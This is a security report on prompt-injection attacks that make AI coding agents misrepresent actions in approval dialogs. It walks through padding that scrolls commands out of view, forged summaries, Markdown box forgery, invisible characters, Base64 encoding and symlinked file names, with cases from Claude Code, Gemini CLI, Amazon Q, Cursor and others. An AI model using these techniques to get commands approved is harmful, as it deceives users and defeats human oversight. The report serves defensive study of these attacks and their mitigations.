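# Attacks that manipulate what AI agents show users at the moment of approval

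## How an agent asks for approval, and what an attacker can change

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a web browser. People use agents to write and test software, sort files, fill in forms and shop. Some of these steps can't be undone, so many agents stop before a risky one and show an approval dialog, which describes the step and asks the user to say yes or no. An attacker who can place text where the agent will read it can sometimes make the dialog misdescribe the step, so that the user approves something harmful, believing it is routine.

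*Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, by the software security company Checkmarx, describes such attacks. HITL stands for "human in the loop", the usual term for a person who must confirm what a machine is about to do. Checkmarx calls forging the dialog "Lies-in-the-Loop".

### Tool calls and injected instructions

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments. A shell takes a command, a file editor takes a file's location and new contents, and a browser may take an address to open or a button to press. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next call. Some tools come with the product, and others are external. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project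 (OWASP), describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a standard way to connect external tools.

After a few rounds, the model is working from a long text written by the user, the company behind the product, the model itself, and whoever wrote the pages and files that the tools returned. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, where the agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or a repository (a project's store of code). In one of OWASP's scenarios, the agent treats instructions hidden in a tool's output as part of its own goal, and sensitive data leaks.

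Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. Fishbein (2026), in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, points out that older software can keep data and instructions apart, whereas a language model processes both as the same kind of input. OWASP ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row in the third version of its list of risks for language-model applications, published in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The headline suggests that the ranking reflects practitioners' judgment of the danger more than a long record of harm.

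If developers cannot stop a model from being fooled, they can still require a person to approve its actions. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) states the premise of the approval dialog, which is that a human who sees what the agent is about to do can refuse anything dangerous. The advice to require approval is widespread. Checkmarx notes that OWASP recommends it against both prompt injection and "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model too much power to act. SC Media, a security news site, reports that OWASP advises requiring explicit confirmation before any irreversible action. Checkmarx also quotes Google as writing that the approach "acts as a final safeguard against unauthorized or unintended actions" after a successful injection.

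Coding agents depend especially heavily on user approval because they routinely run operating-system commands and, according to Checkmarx, usually lack the other protections OWASP recommends. Confining them to a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command does little harm, might be the best solution, but Checkmarx doubts that a properly sandboxed coding agent would still be useful. That leaves the user, who can notice that the model has been manipulated only if the information in the approval dialog does not depend on that model.

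### One approval from start to finish

A developer might ask a coding agent to put a new folder under version control, that is, to start recording the history of changes to its files. The model receives this request along with standing instructions written by the company behind the product. If the agent looks around before starting, it also reads file names and file contents from the disk, and perhaps a page of documentation from the web. An attacker could have written any of the text it reads from these sources.

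The model then proposes a tool call. It picks the tool from a list the product offers, but it can write anything as the argument, which here is the command `git init`. Injected instructions can influence both the choice of tool and every character of the argument. Weng assumes the worst case, an attacker with full control of the agent's reasoning, tool calls, summaries and on-screen text. Real injections are less reliable. Fishbein found that a model sometimes ignored the planted text or followed only part of it, though one or two attempts were enough. The worst case still seems the right assumption for designing a safeguard, since an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

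Before a tool call runs, the product's code decides whether it needs approval. In Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), shell commands, writes to certain files and visits to unfamiliar web addresses normally trigger a dialog. Some products leave the decision to a classifier, which automatically estimates risk, so that they interrupt the user less often. Outside content can steer the agent towards an action that the rules allow without approval, even though it does not set these rules.

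If the call needs approval, the product's code assembles the dialog. Checkmarx shows an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that displays the command `git init` and asks for permission to run it. Some Claude Code dialogs also include a one-line description of what the agent is trying to do. A one-pixel border separates the dialog from the rest of the terminal, the text window in which the agent runs. The parts of the dialog look alike on screen but come from different sources.

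| What the user sees | Who supplies it | What outside content can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| The question, the answer options, the border | The product's code | It cannot reword them, but it can crowd them with other text or, where a product fails to neutralise formatting codes, imitate them |
| The command or other argument | The model, in its tool call | Injected instructions can dictate it |
| The one-line description | Usually the model | Injected instructions can make it false |
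| Names of files and scripts | The file system, and before that whoever named the files | An attacker who contributed the files chose the names |
| A web address or text from a page | The website | The site's owner, or anyone who can post there, wrote it |

Checkmarx knows that a remote attacker can tamper with the one-line description through indirect prompt injection, but not how Claude Code or any other agent constructs it.

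The user then answers the dialog, and in a sound product only the user can. Weng makes this a formal requirement that the agent be unable to draw over the dialog or answer it, and considers it hardest to meet in a plain terminal on a shared machine. Even where the requirement is met, an attacker who has shaped the dialog has considerable influence over the user's answer.

After the user approves, the product passes the command to the shell, and the operating system carries it out by starting a program, changing a file or sending a network request. The agent's narration, its description of what it is about to do, is not attached to the command and has no effect on what happens, so a false narration causes no error message or crash. Unless someone has built a check that compares the narration with the tool call, only the user can notice a mismatch.

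Weng describes the problem as a human approving a summary that the agent wrote. That is slightly too broad for the Claude Code dialog, which also contains the actual command, so a careful user could in principle ignore the description and read only the command. But an attacker can surround a harmful command with so much harmless text that it scrolls out of view. Including the actual command in the dialog therefore helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

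### Four ways an approval can fail

Notation adapted from Weng distinguishes the cases. Let *A* be the action waiting for approval, *R* what the user sees of it, and *A′* the action that runs. An approval works when *R* accurately shows everything about *A* that matters for security, and *A′* is the same as *A*.

A representation mismatch occurs when *R* omits or misstates a material part of *A*. The user then reads a description that is milder than the harmful action already awaiting approval. Lies-in-the-Loop attacks aim to create this mismatch, which is the central problem of approval manipulation. The remedy is to change how the product composes the dialog.

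In a post-approval substitution, by contrast, the dialog is accurate. The user reads a true description of action *A* and approves it, but a different action, *A′*, then runs under that approval. Security engineers call the general pattern "time of check to time of use" because something changes between the check and the use. A better-written dialog would not prevent this. The product has to tie each approval to one exact action and refuse everything else, a measure known as binding. Users will find the two failures hard to tell apart because in both cases what ran differs from what was on the screen.

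Sometimes no dialog appears for the harmful step. Fishbein reported in July 2026 that a Kiro user approved only the fetching of a web page, but hidden instructions in the page led the agent to rewrite the settings file that lists which programs Kiro starts. The rewrite required no approval, and Kiro then ran the attacker's program. In some cases a pop-up asked about the changed settings, but Kiro loaded them whatever the user answered. The attack didn't need to misdescribe the harmful step on screen, because no rule protected the settings file. AWS had fixed the flaw by April.

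Finally, a user may approve a harmful action even when the dialog shows it clearly and correctly, perhaps out of haste, inexperience or the habit of clicking yes after dozens of harmless dialogs. Weng deliberately leaves this case out and compares the approval dialog to a hardware wallet, a small device that displays a payment before its owner confirms it. The device can guarantee that the display is accurate, but not that the owner understands it. This case and missing dialogs are both serious, but neither gives the user a false picture of the action, so they fall outside the subject of manipulated approvals.

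It is not always clear whether a dialog is false or the user just doesn't understand it. For example, an attacker can have the command encoded as a string of letters and digits that the computer decodes as it runs. The dialog can then show the command exactly, and the user still can't tell what it will do. Weng counts this as a way of forging an approval, which seems right, because the dialog doesn't show the command's effect, which is what matters. A command that only names a script raises a similar problem, because the name is accurate but the behaviour depends on a file whose contents the user may never have seen.

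### Where the problem sits in security catalogues

Interfaces that mislead people at the moment of decision are much older than AI agents. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw, which has included this type since 2006. The entry, *CWE-451*, covers user interfaces that fail to represent critical information properly, so that the information or its source is obscured or can be forged. Its subtypes include wrong information, one window laid over another, and text cut off before the dangerous part. They also include displays in which important and unimportant text look too similar to tell apart quickly, a description that fits a long command inside a one-pixel border.

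One of MITRE's examples is a permission dialog. An application removed certain control characters from a file name before showing it to the user but kept them in the name it acted on, so a user could grant access to the wrong file. This representation mismatch did not involve a language model. CVELogic's *CWE 451*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists a June 2026 flaw in the agent OpenClaw in the same class. OpenClaw's approval display cut off part of its content.

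The entry still fits only loosely. MITRE considers it too broad, plans to break it up, and tells analysts to check the two narrower entries under it first. Those cover look-alike letters and overlapping windows or frames, so neither fits a false sentence from a model. MITRE suggests checking input and planning how to display unusual characters, which would catch much hidden or garbled text but not a short, grammatical, printable description that is untrue. A neighbouring entry, CWE-356, covers software that takes a potentially unsafe action without involving the user, and it suits the Kiro case better.

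OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents, released in December 2025, includes one that focuses on the person, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" (ASI09). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarize the incidents behind it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions." This risk includes more than forged dialogs. An agent might show the exact command in the dialog but, in the conversation just above it, give a soothing and false reason for running it. ASI09 plainly covers that case, while CWE-451 covers it only if the conversation counts as part of the interface.

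OWASP's longer guide to agent threats distinguishes two kinds of attack on the people who use or oversee agents. In "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", attackers exploit the limits of a reviewer's attention, and in "Human Manipulation", they use an agent to exploit the trust a user has come to place in it. Against manipulation, the guide's summary recommends monitoring the agent's behaviour, restricting its tools, limiting its ability to print links, and filtering its responses, possibly with another model. Such a filter may well stop a suspicious message, but it would also need to see the command itself to recognise a false but innocent-looking description of it.

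## Injected text that changes what the dialog says and shows

The model generates the command shown in an approval dialog and usually the one-line description too, so a hostile sentence in a web page or file it has read can appear in the dialog, either reworded or copied verbatim.

To get a harmful command past the user, injected text must put the command into the tool call, which is ordinary prompt injection, and also make the dialog around the command look harmless. If it did only the first, the user would see an odd command under an accurate description and might well refuse.

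This can succeed even when the agent isn't working against the user. Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, the September 2025 post that introduced the attack, describes convincing the agent that a dangerous action is much safer than it is. The agent then repeats the false account to the user. Asking the agent whether the command is safe is a weak check because its answer depends on the same injected text.

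### A fake security fix that opened a calculator

Checkmarx tested the attack on Claude Code, which it chose partly because Anthropic is known for taking safety reports seriously. The test began with the routine job of handling an issue on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Outsiders can post an issue on a public project to report a bug or ask for a change. Anthropic's best-practice guide recommended a custom command that makes Claude Code fetch an issue, work out the problem, test code with the user's permission and propose a fix. Checkmarx assumed that many developers had set this up.

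The researchers posted an issue that looked like a notice about security reviews. It contained instructions for the agent to run a command with a long block of text attached. The command opened the Windows calculator, a harmless stand-in for anything else the user's account had permission to run.

When the user asked Claude Code to handle the issue, the agent followed the planted instructions and showed a dialog asking whether to proceed. The user saw only that question and the last lines of the long text above it. The line that started the calculator was at the top, beyond the edge of the terminal window, and came into view only when Checkmarx made the window taller. The dialog included the real command, but Claude Code accepted the user's approval even though that line had never been on screen.

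In Checkmarx's next version, the long text in the dialog looked like the agent's own security report. It warned of a critical flaw in a named file of the user's project, explained how someone might exploit it and recommended a repair. The supposed flaw was a command injection, a weakness that lets an outsider run commands on someone else's machine. When the user pressed Enter to repair it, they ran a command that an outsider had supplied. Checkmarx compares the false urgency to that of a successful phishing campaign.

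Every developer who tried this version approved the command. All had agreed to take part in a test, but Checkmarx does not say how many there were in either of its two posts on the attack, and it reports no comparison group. It also warns that not every run reproduced the attack, because a model's behaviour varies. The developers presumably saw runs in which the forgery had come out well. If so, the result is much better evidence of how convincing a successful forgery can be than of how often the whole attack would succeed.

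Checkmarx ran a further test for readers who might expect the model to refuse a command more plainly malicious than opening a calculator. It published a software package whose installation script tried to give an outsider remote control of the machine, then used similar cover text to get Claude Code to install it. Claude Code ran the installation, and the remote connection failed only because the test machine lacked a program that the script needed. The test doesn't quite show that the model would run a plainly malicious command, because the harmful instruction was inside the package and the command itself only asked for an installation.

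Anthropic received Checkmarx's reports on 27 and 28 August 2025 and considered them outside its threat model. Checkmarx's September post offered little except advice to be more suspicious. In December, Checkmarx published a second post describing more ways to forge a dialog and some measures that agent developers could take.

### A false summary above a true command

Anthropic's documentation shows an example of the current Claude Code dialog, with the description "Run the test suite" above the command `npm test`. Such a description helps when a command is long or unfamiliar. If injected instructions falsify it, as Checkmarx showed in its second post, the user reads a reassuring description above a command that does something else, and no check compares the two.

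A false summary is most dangerous to people who use a coding agent because they can't read shell commands, since they can't check the summary against the command. Even an experienced developer may skip reading the command after dozens of accurate summaries, because the summary is there to save that effort.

Checkmarx suggests generating the description last, from the finished dialog, so that the description can also reflect the command's risk. This would stop a web page or a GitHub issue from supplying the description directly. But the command may contain the attacker's prose, as it did in the calculator test, and that prose can also mislead a second model that writes the description. Checkmarx makes the same objection to using a model as a filter between the agent and the user. Fixed rules that derive the description from the real action would avoid the problem, at least for commands the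 rules can interpret.

### Harmless text that pushes the command out of view

Padding works even if the description is accurate or absent. A terminal prints from top to bottom and leaves the user at the end of the output, next to the approval question, so enough text after a command pushes the command off the screen. In the calculator test, most of this text was a comment, which the shell ignores, so it changed what the user saw without changing what ran.

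Scrolling up would have exposed the calculator. But according to the December post, an attacker can put harmless text before the command as well as after it, so a user who scrolls to the top sees only more harmless text. To find the command, the user has to read the whole block.

Claude Code did not limit the length of the command, separate the part that would run from the comments, or wait until the whole command had been on screen before accepting an answer. Checkmarx recommends a length limit, since very long dialogs rarely help anybody, but doesn't consider it much of a defence on its own. A product that trims a command to fit the limit may itself hide the dangerous part, much as OpenClaw's approval display did by cutting off some of its content. It would be safer to refuse the command or warn that some of it is not visible.

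For long commands that are legitimate, Checkmarx proposes that products start programs through operating-system interfaces that keep a program's name separate from its arguments. A product could then split a long request into several short dialogs, where an unexpected program would be easier to notice. Injected text that landed among the arguments would also be less likely to run as a command. However, people would have more dialogs to answer, which would make approving them more of a habit.

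Better visual design helps too. The thin border around Claude Code's dialog makes it easy to mistake injected content for the product's own text. Checkmarx found the boundary clearer in Copilot Chat, Microsoft's coding assistant for VS Code, and advises users to consider agents with richer interfaces.

### Markdown that could redraw the dialog

Richer interfaces carry an additional risk, which Checkmarx found in Copilot Chat. They often use Markdown, which uses ordinary punctuation marks to create headings, links and code boxes. If the product does not neutralise these marks in outside text, that text can change the layout of the screen.

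An attacker could in theory use this to forge a dialog almost perfectly. The injected text would end the box containing the real command early, add enough explanation to push that box out of view, and then open a new box containing a harmless command. Because the product itself would format the false box, the user could not tell from its borders and colours that the command inside was not the one waiting to run.

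Checkmarx described this attack only as a hypothetical, although it guesses that some agent is already vulnerable or will be. In its demonstration, Copilot Chat displayed the command correctly, as plain text inside a code box, and turned the same text into formatted Markdown only after the user had approved or skipped the command. The user therefore answered an accurate dialog. The researchers also typed the instructions to the agent themselves instead of hiding them in content that it read. They showed that the part of the screen where approvals appear lacked a clean-up step.

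An old technique from web security fixes this by neutralising any formatting marks in outside text so that it displays as plain text. Microsoft decided that the behaviour was not a vulnerability and closed the report on 4 November 2025 without a fix.

### Blank space and invisible characters

Unlike padding with readable text, padding with blank space or invisible characters can leave nothing on the screen to arouse suspicion. The best-documented case involves Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. Google released it on 25 June 2025, and two days later the security company Tracebit reported that the agent could run malicious commands without the user's knowledge.

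In Tracebit's demonstration, a user asks Gemini CLI to describe an unfamiliar repository. The repository contains a harmless program and a README, the file that normally introduces a project. This README holds the full text of a well-known software licence, with instructions buried in the middle. An engineer would recognise the licence within a few words and stop reading, but the agent reads the whole file.

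The agent first asks permission to use `grep`, a standard text-search program, to find set-up instructions in the README. This dialog is accurate and the search is harmless. Gemini CLI also offers to stop asking about `grep` for the rest of the session, and many users would accept because the agent often needs more than one search.

The next command also began with `grep`, but a second command followed it on the same line and sent the user's environment variables to an outside server. These are settings that programs read when they start, and they often include passwords or access keys. Gemini CLI checked only the start of the line, which matched the permission already given, so it ran the whole line without a new dialog. It printed every command it ran, even those already allowed, but a long run of blank characters in this line hid the rest, so the user saw what looked like an ordinary search.

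Gemini CLI failed to split the line into separate commands and compare each with the user's permissions, so the theft ran without an approval dialog. It also failed to display the full line, so the blank space hid the theft from the user. If Google had fixed only the display, the user would have seen the theft just after it happened.

Google fixed both faults in version 0.1.14, released on 25 July 2025. When Tracebit repeated the attack, the whole command was visible and the agent asked for approval of the additional programs. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* adds that the fixed version requests permission for every shell command in a line, even if the user has already allowed the first. Earlier victims may never find out that they were attacked because, according to Tracebit, the agent's local logs appeared to record what users typed but not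 what the agent ran.

Several other people independently reported the matching flaw within that month. Tracebit also tried its attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and neither appeared vulnerable. Both tools analysed commands more carefully before comparing them with a user's permissions, and their models were more resistant to the planted instructions.

Invisible characters caused a related problem in Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character, includes a set of "tag" characters that most programs do not display. *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, showed that the model behind Amazon Q could read these characters and follow instructions written in them. A developer could open a file containing these characters, see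 nothing unusual, and ask the agent to explain it. Hidden instructions worked less reliably than visible ones because the model sometimes refused.

Here the characters hid instructions in the file, but they can also affect approval more directly. AWS's bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) states that Amazon Q could run `find`, `grep` and `echo` without asking the user, and that invisible control characters could in some cases obscure these commands. The `find` command searches for files, but Embrace The Red had shown that it could be made to start other programs. AWS began requiring confirmation for all three commands on 17 July 2025, and on 29 July for `ping` and `dig`, two network tools that could leak data.

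Requiring confirmation fixes the missing dialog, but if the command still contains invisible characters that the new dialog doesn't show, the user approves text they can't see. Embrace The Red had recommended removing or neutralising these characters before the agent processes any text, which addresses both hidden instructions and hidden commands. AWS told the blog's author that it had resolved the invisible-text report as of 8 August 2025.

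Claude Code also had a display flaw of this kind. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates*, reports that the release of 6 August 2026 fixed a fault that let tabs or invisible Unicode characters hide parts of a command from the approval dialog. The release also fixed a fault that let specially written commands hide parts of themselves from the product's automatic permission checks. Gemini CLI had needed both kinds of fix a year earlier. Claude Code's good result in Tracebit's test showed that it resisted one attack, but did not rule out others of the same type.

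### Encoded commands that the user can see but not read

A command encoded in Base64 can be unreadable even when the dialog shows all of it. A computer can decode this common encoding instantly without a key, but hardly anyone can read it by eye.

Weng gives an example in which the agent describes a step as "Apply the recommended editor settings". The command actually decodes a string embedded in it and runs the result, which downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. Weng constructed this case to illustrate the problem and did not test it on a commercial agent, but it only requires the product to display the command as written and accept the model's description, neither of which is unusual.

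The dialog lacks a step that decodes the string before displaying it. Weng's prototype unpacks the string and warns that the command will run code fetched from the network. Software cannot decode everything, and a compiled program, for instance, may reveal little about its behaviour. In such cases the dialog should tell the user that the product can't determine the command's effect, instead of presenting the string as if it were an explanation.

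Scrolling and taller windows don't help against encoding, and a length limit helps little because an encoded command can be short. Unlike invisible characters, though, encoding leaves a strange-looking string in plain sight. A cautious user who sees a long run of random letters in a request to change editor settings can refuse for that reason alone. That user would also refuse some legitimate commands, because ordinary software uses Base64 too.

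### What current versions show

Anthropic has changed Claude Code's approval dialogs several times since Checkmarx's reports. According to the product's changelog (Anthropic, 2026), an improvement of 18 August ensures that a dialog's text always matches what the user's permission would cover. The dialog also no longer offers "don't ask again" when it cannot display the contents in full. This limits the damage from a hidden command, because a user who overlooks it can approve it once but cannot give it standing permission. The changelog entry includes no similar restriction on one-time approval.

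The release also fixed a dialog that could mislead users even without an attacker. *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes the problem, which affected notebooks, documents that combine text and code in separate cells. When Claude Code could not read a notebook or a cell, the dialog for approving the cell's deletion or replacement left out its existing contents without saying so. A user could have thought the cell was empty. The dialog now explains why the contents are missing.

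On 30 October 2026, Claude Code adopted a stricter rule for its list of recently blocked tool calls, which the user can review and approve. According to Anthropic, the user can no longer approve a call from this list if they can't read it in full, including when the terminal is too short to show it. Checkmarx's calculator command went unseen under that same condition. The changelog does not extend the rule to the ordinary dialog.

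Many Claude Code users now see far fewer dialogs. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" since 14 August, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. A forged dialog cannot deceive a user who never sees it, but the attacker's command still has to get past the classifier.

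Claude Code goes back to showing approval dialogs if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, and the agent can't make progress. This may be a bad time to rely on the user's judgment, because an agent following injected instructions would probably be blocked repeatedly. The user may also have had little recent practice reading dialogs.

The other two products are being phased out, at least for some users. Google announced in May 2026 that Gemini CLI would stop serving individual users of its free, Pro and Ultra plans on 18 June, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). Organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences keep it, and Google directs everyone else to a newer set of tools called Antigravity. Tracebit tested the repaired Gemini CLI in 2025, so its result doesn't show how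 Antigravity displays a command.

AWS will support Amazon Q's code editor plugins until 30 April 2027, according to its *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support*, and recommends Kiro as the replacement. Moving to Kiro does not by itself fix the approval problems, because Kiro has had its own, including the unprotected settings file that Fishbein reported in 2026.

### One forged dialog compared with the action

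An attacker has to falsify only a small part of a dialog, as this invented example shows. A developer asks Claude Code to run a project's tests in manual mode, where it asks before running any command that isn't already permitted. A page of the project's documentation contains injected instructions that lead the agent to propose a command that runs the tests and then sends a file of passwords to an outside server. Long, harmless comments fill the space before and after the part that sends the file. The layout below follows the example in Anthropic's documentation.

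| Part of the dialog | What the user sees | What is true of the waiting action |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Bash command" | Correct. Bash is a common shell, and the agent does want to run a shell command |
| Description | "Run the test suite" | Incomplete. The command runs the tests and also sends out passwords |
| Command, visible part | The end of some notes about testing | These are comments, and the shell will ignore them |
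| Command, part out of view | Nothing | The tests run, then a second step reads the password file and contacts the server |
| Notice | "This command requires approval" | Correct, but harmless commands carry the same notice |
| Question | "Do you want to proceed?" | The answer covers both steps, not only the tests |
| "Yes" | Permission to run the tests | Permission to run the tests and send the passwords |
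| "Yes, and don't ask again" | Fewer interruptions during testing | Standing permission for later commands that fit the pattern shown |
| "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | Fewer interruptions in general | Approval of this command, after which a classifier reviews later actions |
| "No" | The tests do not run | Correct, and the passwords stay where they are |

Claude Code's own wording is accurate throughout. The description is partly true, because the tests do run, and their normal results will later appear to confirm it. The user has asked for tests, reads that the agent wants to run tests, sees notes about tests, and approves. The user's only careless step is not scrolling through a long block of comments.

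In current versions of Claude Code, the "don't ask again" option should disappear if the product detects that it can't display the full command. An observant user might wonder why the option is missing, but its absence is easy to overlook, and choosing "Yes" would still release the passwords.

In the notation adapted from Weng, three facts about the action *A* matter for security: it reads a password file, contacts an outside server, and sends the file's contents to that server. The user's view *R* contains none of them. Correcting the model's description would help, but the product could also leave it unchanged and add two lines of its own, naming the file the command will read and the server it will contact. Either line would look wrong in a request to run some tests.

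## File and script names that hide the real effect

Showing a file's name in an approval dialog protects the user only if the name accurately indicates what the action will do. A file name may point to a file somewhere else, and a script's name doesn't show what commands it contains. Even if the dialog quotes the agent's tool call exactly, without padding, invisible characters or a false description, the user can still approve something quite different from what they intended.

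### Symbolic links

A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file system entry that points to another file or folder. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the target instead. Symlinks have many ordinary uses, such as letting two projects share a folder, but they have caused security problems since the early days of Unix because a program may check one name and then write to a different file.

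Suppose a project contains a link called `notes.txt` that points to a file of passwords in the user's home folder. An edit to `notes.txt` changes the password file. To find out which file the edit will change, a product has to resolve the path, which means following every link until it reaches a real location. This is quick and needs no language model. If the product shows the unresolved path, the user thinks they are approving an edit to some notes when it will change the password file. This is a representation mismatch, even though the dialog repeats the tool call exactly.

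Automatic rules can fail in the same way. Before version 2.1.7, Claude Code could read a file that the user had explicitly blocked if it reached the file through a symbolic link, according to GCVE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026).

### Six coding assistants and one disguised settings file

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, is the broadest comparison of products. It tested six assistants, including Google's Antigravity. Wiz is a cloud security company that Google owns, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*.

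The researchers built a repository containing `project_settings.json`, which looked like a settings file but was a link to a file in the developer's home folder. That file lists who may log in to the machine over SSH, a standard method of remote access. The repository's README asked for the settings to be updated and supplied the new text, which was an attacker's key. A developer who downloaded the repository and asked the agent to set it up would see a routine configuration step. Once the agent had written the key, the attacker could log in without a password if the machine accepted remote logins.

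All six assistants wrote through the link, but they differed in what they showed the user and when.

| Product | What the user saw | When the agent wrote to the real file | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" | After approval | Wiz found a warning in versions 2.1.173 and later; Anthropic dates it to 2.1.32 |
| Cursor | The proposed change, labelled with the link's name | After the user clicked Accept | Version 3.0 |
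| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's path | After approval | Google deployed a fix on 22 May 2026; Wiz lists version 1.19.6, but it's unclear whether that is the faulty or the repaired version |
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button | Before the button appeared | Language server 1.69.0 |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons | Before the buttons appeared | None by 8 July 2026 |
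| Augment | No request for consent | Immediately | None by 8 July 2026 |

In Amazon Q and Windsurf, the button that looked like a request for approval only undid a change the agent had already made. Making the change first lets a developer try out ordinary code before deciding whether to keep it, but it's much riskier for a file that controls remote access, which can take effect as soon as the agent saves it. Rejecting the change might remove the key, but the attacker could already have used it. A user who thinks the agent has only changed a project setting also has little reason to reject the change.

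Some agents identified the real target before they wrote to it. Amazon Q recognised the link in its reasoning, the text a model produces while working out its next step, and went ahead anyway. Claude Code described the file in its reasoning as "a symbolic link to the Claude settings file", but asked the user only about `project_settings.json`. Augment remarked in the chat that the supposed settings file was really a configuration file for zsh, a common shell, and then wrote to it without asking. Wiz attributes the same remark, word for word, to Claude Code, so one of the attributions may be a mistake. Claude Code's remark about the symbolic link still supports the finding that it had identified the real target.

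In these cases the model's account was more accurate than the dialog, the reverse of an attack that forges the description. But injected text can also influence the model's reasoning, so the product should resolve the link itself instead of relying on the model.

The official records of the fixes don't quite match Wiz's account. *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, the entry for Cursor in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a missing dialog rather than a misleading one. Cursor tried to resolve a path before writing. When that failed, for instance because the target did not exist yet, it used the original path and wrote without approval, when it should have refused or at least asked. Wiz may have found a second route to the same result, but the record doesn't establish whether version 3.0 also changed the path that users see before they click Accept.

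It is similarly unclear whether Amazon Q now waits for the user's answer before writing edits to disk. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) attributes the flaw to a missing check on links that lead outside the workspace, the folder the user has opened for the agent. AWS offers no workaround other than the update, and doesn't mention whether the agent writes changes before or after asking. The new check may block writes through such links while ordinary edits still reach the disk before the user has answered.

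Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the link warning to Claude Code in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz reported the problem, but Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. If both are right, the warning existed but did not appear in Wiz's test. Anthropic had rejected the report as outside its threat model because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit.

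### A video file copied over the agent's settings

Six weeks before Wiz published its study, *SymJack*, by Utevsky (2026) of the security company Adversa AI, described a related attack on agents that run in a terminal. That attack used a shell command to copy a linked file, whereas the agents in Wiz's tests edited one.

Many agents protect their own settings files against their built-in editing tools, but check shell commands mainly by their text. In Utevsky's demonstration, a developer opened an unfamiliar repository in Claude Code, accepted the usual prompt to trust the folder, and typed a greeting. Instructions in the repository then led the agent to request permission to copy a video file into a documentation folder. The "video" actually contained settings for the agent, and the destination was a link to the agent's settings file.

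After the developer approved the copy and a second one like it, the settings listed a new program, which Claude Code ran at the next restart with all the user's permissions and outside any sandbox. Checking the settings files beforehand would not have exposed the attack, because they were empty until the approved copies filled them. In the attack Fishbein reported, Kiro made this kind of rewrite without asking the user for approval.

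Utevsky confirmed the technique on Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI, Cursor's terminal agent, GitHub Copilot CLI, xAI's Grok Build and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Copilot warned only about links that led outside the project, and the warning gave the link's own name or location instead of the target's. Cursor was the only product that asked before starting a program listed in a project's settings, so Utevsky's version for Cursor overwrote the user's global settings instead. None of the companies had accepted the report as a new vulnerability by 27 May 2026, though GitHub and xAI had not yet replied.

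On a developer's own machine, the attack works only if someone accepts a dialog. Automated build servers often trust their workspace and approve an agent's tool calls automatically, so the same repository could take over an agent there without anyone's approval.

### Repairs that covered only some routes

Anthropic changed Claude Code a few weeks after rejecting Utevsky's report. Utevsky says the new version shows the real destination of a copy, but a before-and-after comparison on the same page shows that version 2.1.129 did so only partly. For one of the project's settings files, the new warning still showed the link's name. For a private SSH key outside the project, the main "Yes" option had no warning. The sensitive folder's name appeared only in the option to allow permanent access to it, which a user in a hurry would have little reason to read.

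Shell commands are hard to cover completely because there are many ways to write the same operation. Until 9 November 2026, Anthropic did not give copy and move commands the same path checks when they used the program's full location, such as `/bin/cp`, as when they used its short name. When enabled, a setting introduced on 30 October makes Claude Code's tools for writing and editing files refuse any path outside the working directories, whatever the permission mode, so the user no longer makes the decision. The setting applies to those tools, while SymJack used the shell.

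Resolving a link once may not be enough. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, version 2.1.251 fixed a flaw that let file tools follow a link changed after the permission check.

The fix also seems not to cover one of Claude Code's interfaces. 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, reports a security researcher's claim that the extension for the code editor VS Code, which has more than 30 million installs, still hid the real destination in version 2.1.322. In the researcher's test, the dialog showed a request to write `test.txt` in a folder called `helpdocs`, which seemed to be part of the project. The folder was a link to a location outside the project, and the dialog didn't show this.

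In some permission modes, the extension can also rename files in the project without asking. An agent under an attacker's influence could therefore give a link a name very similar to one the user trusts. The researcher recommends running `realpath`, which prints where a path really leads, before approving a request. This works, but users have to check even paths that look ordinary, because an attacker would choose those.

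### A script whose name was all the user saw

Resolving links doesn't help when the name leads to the right file but the file's contents are harmful. *Nothing to See Here* (Padilla Soqui, 2026) describes such a case, which the security company Straiker found in June 2026 while testing Google's Antigravity.

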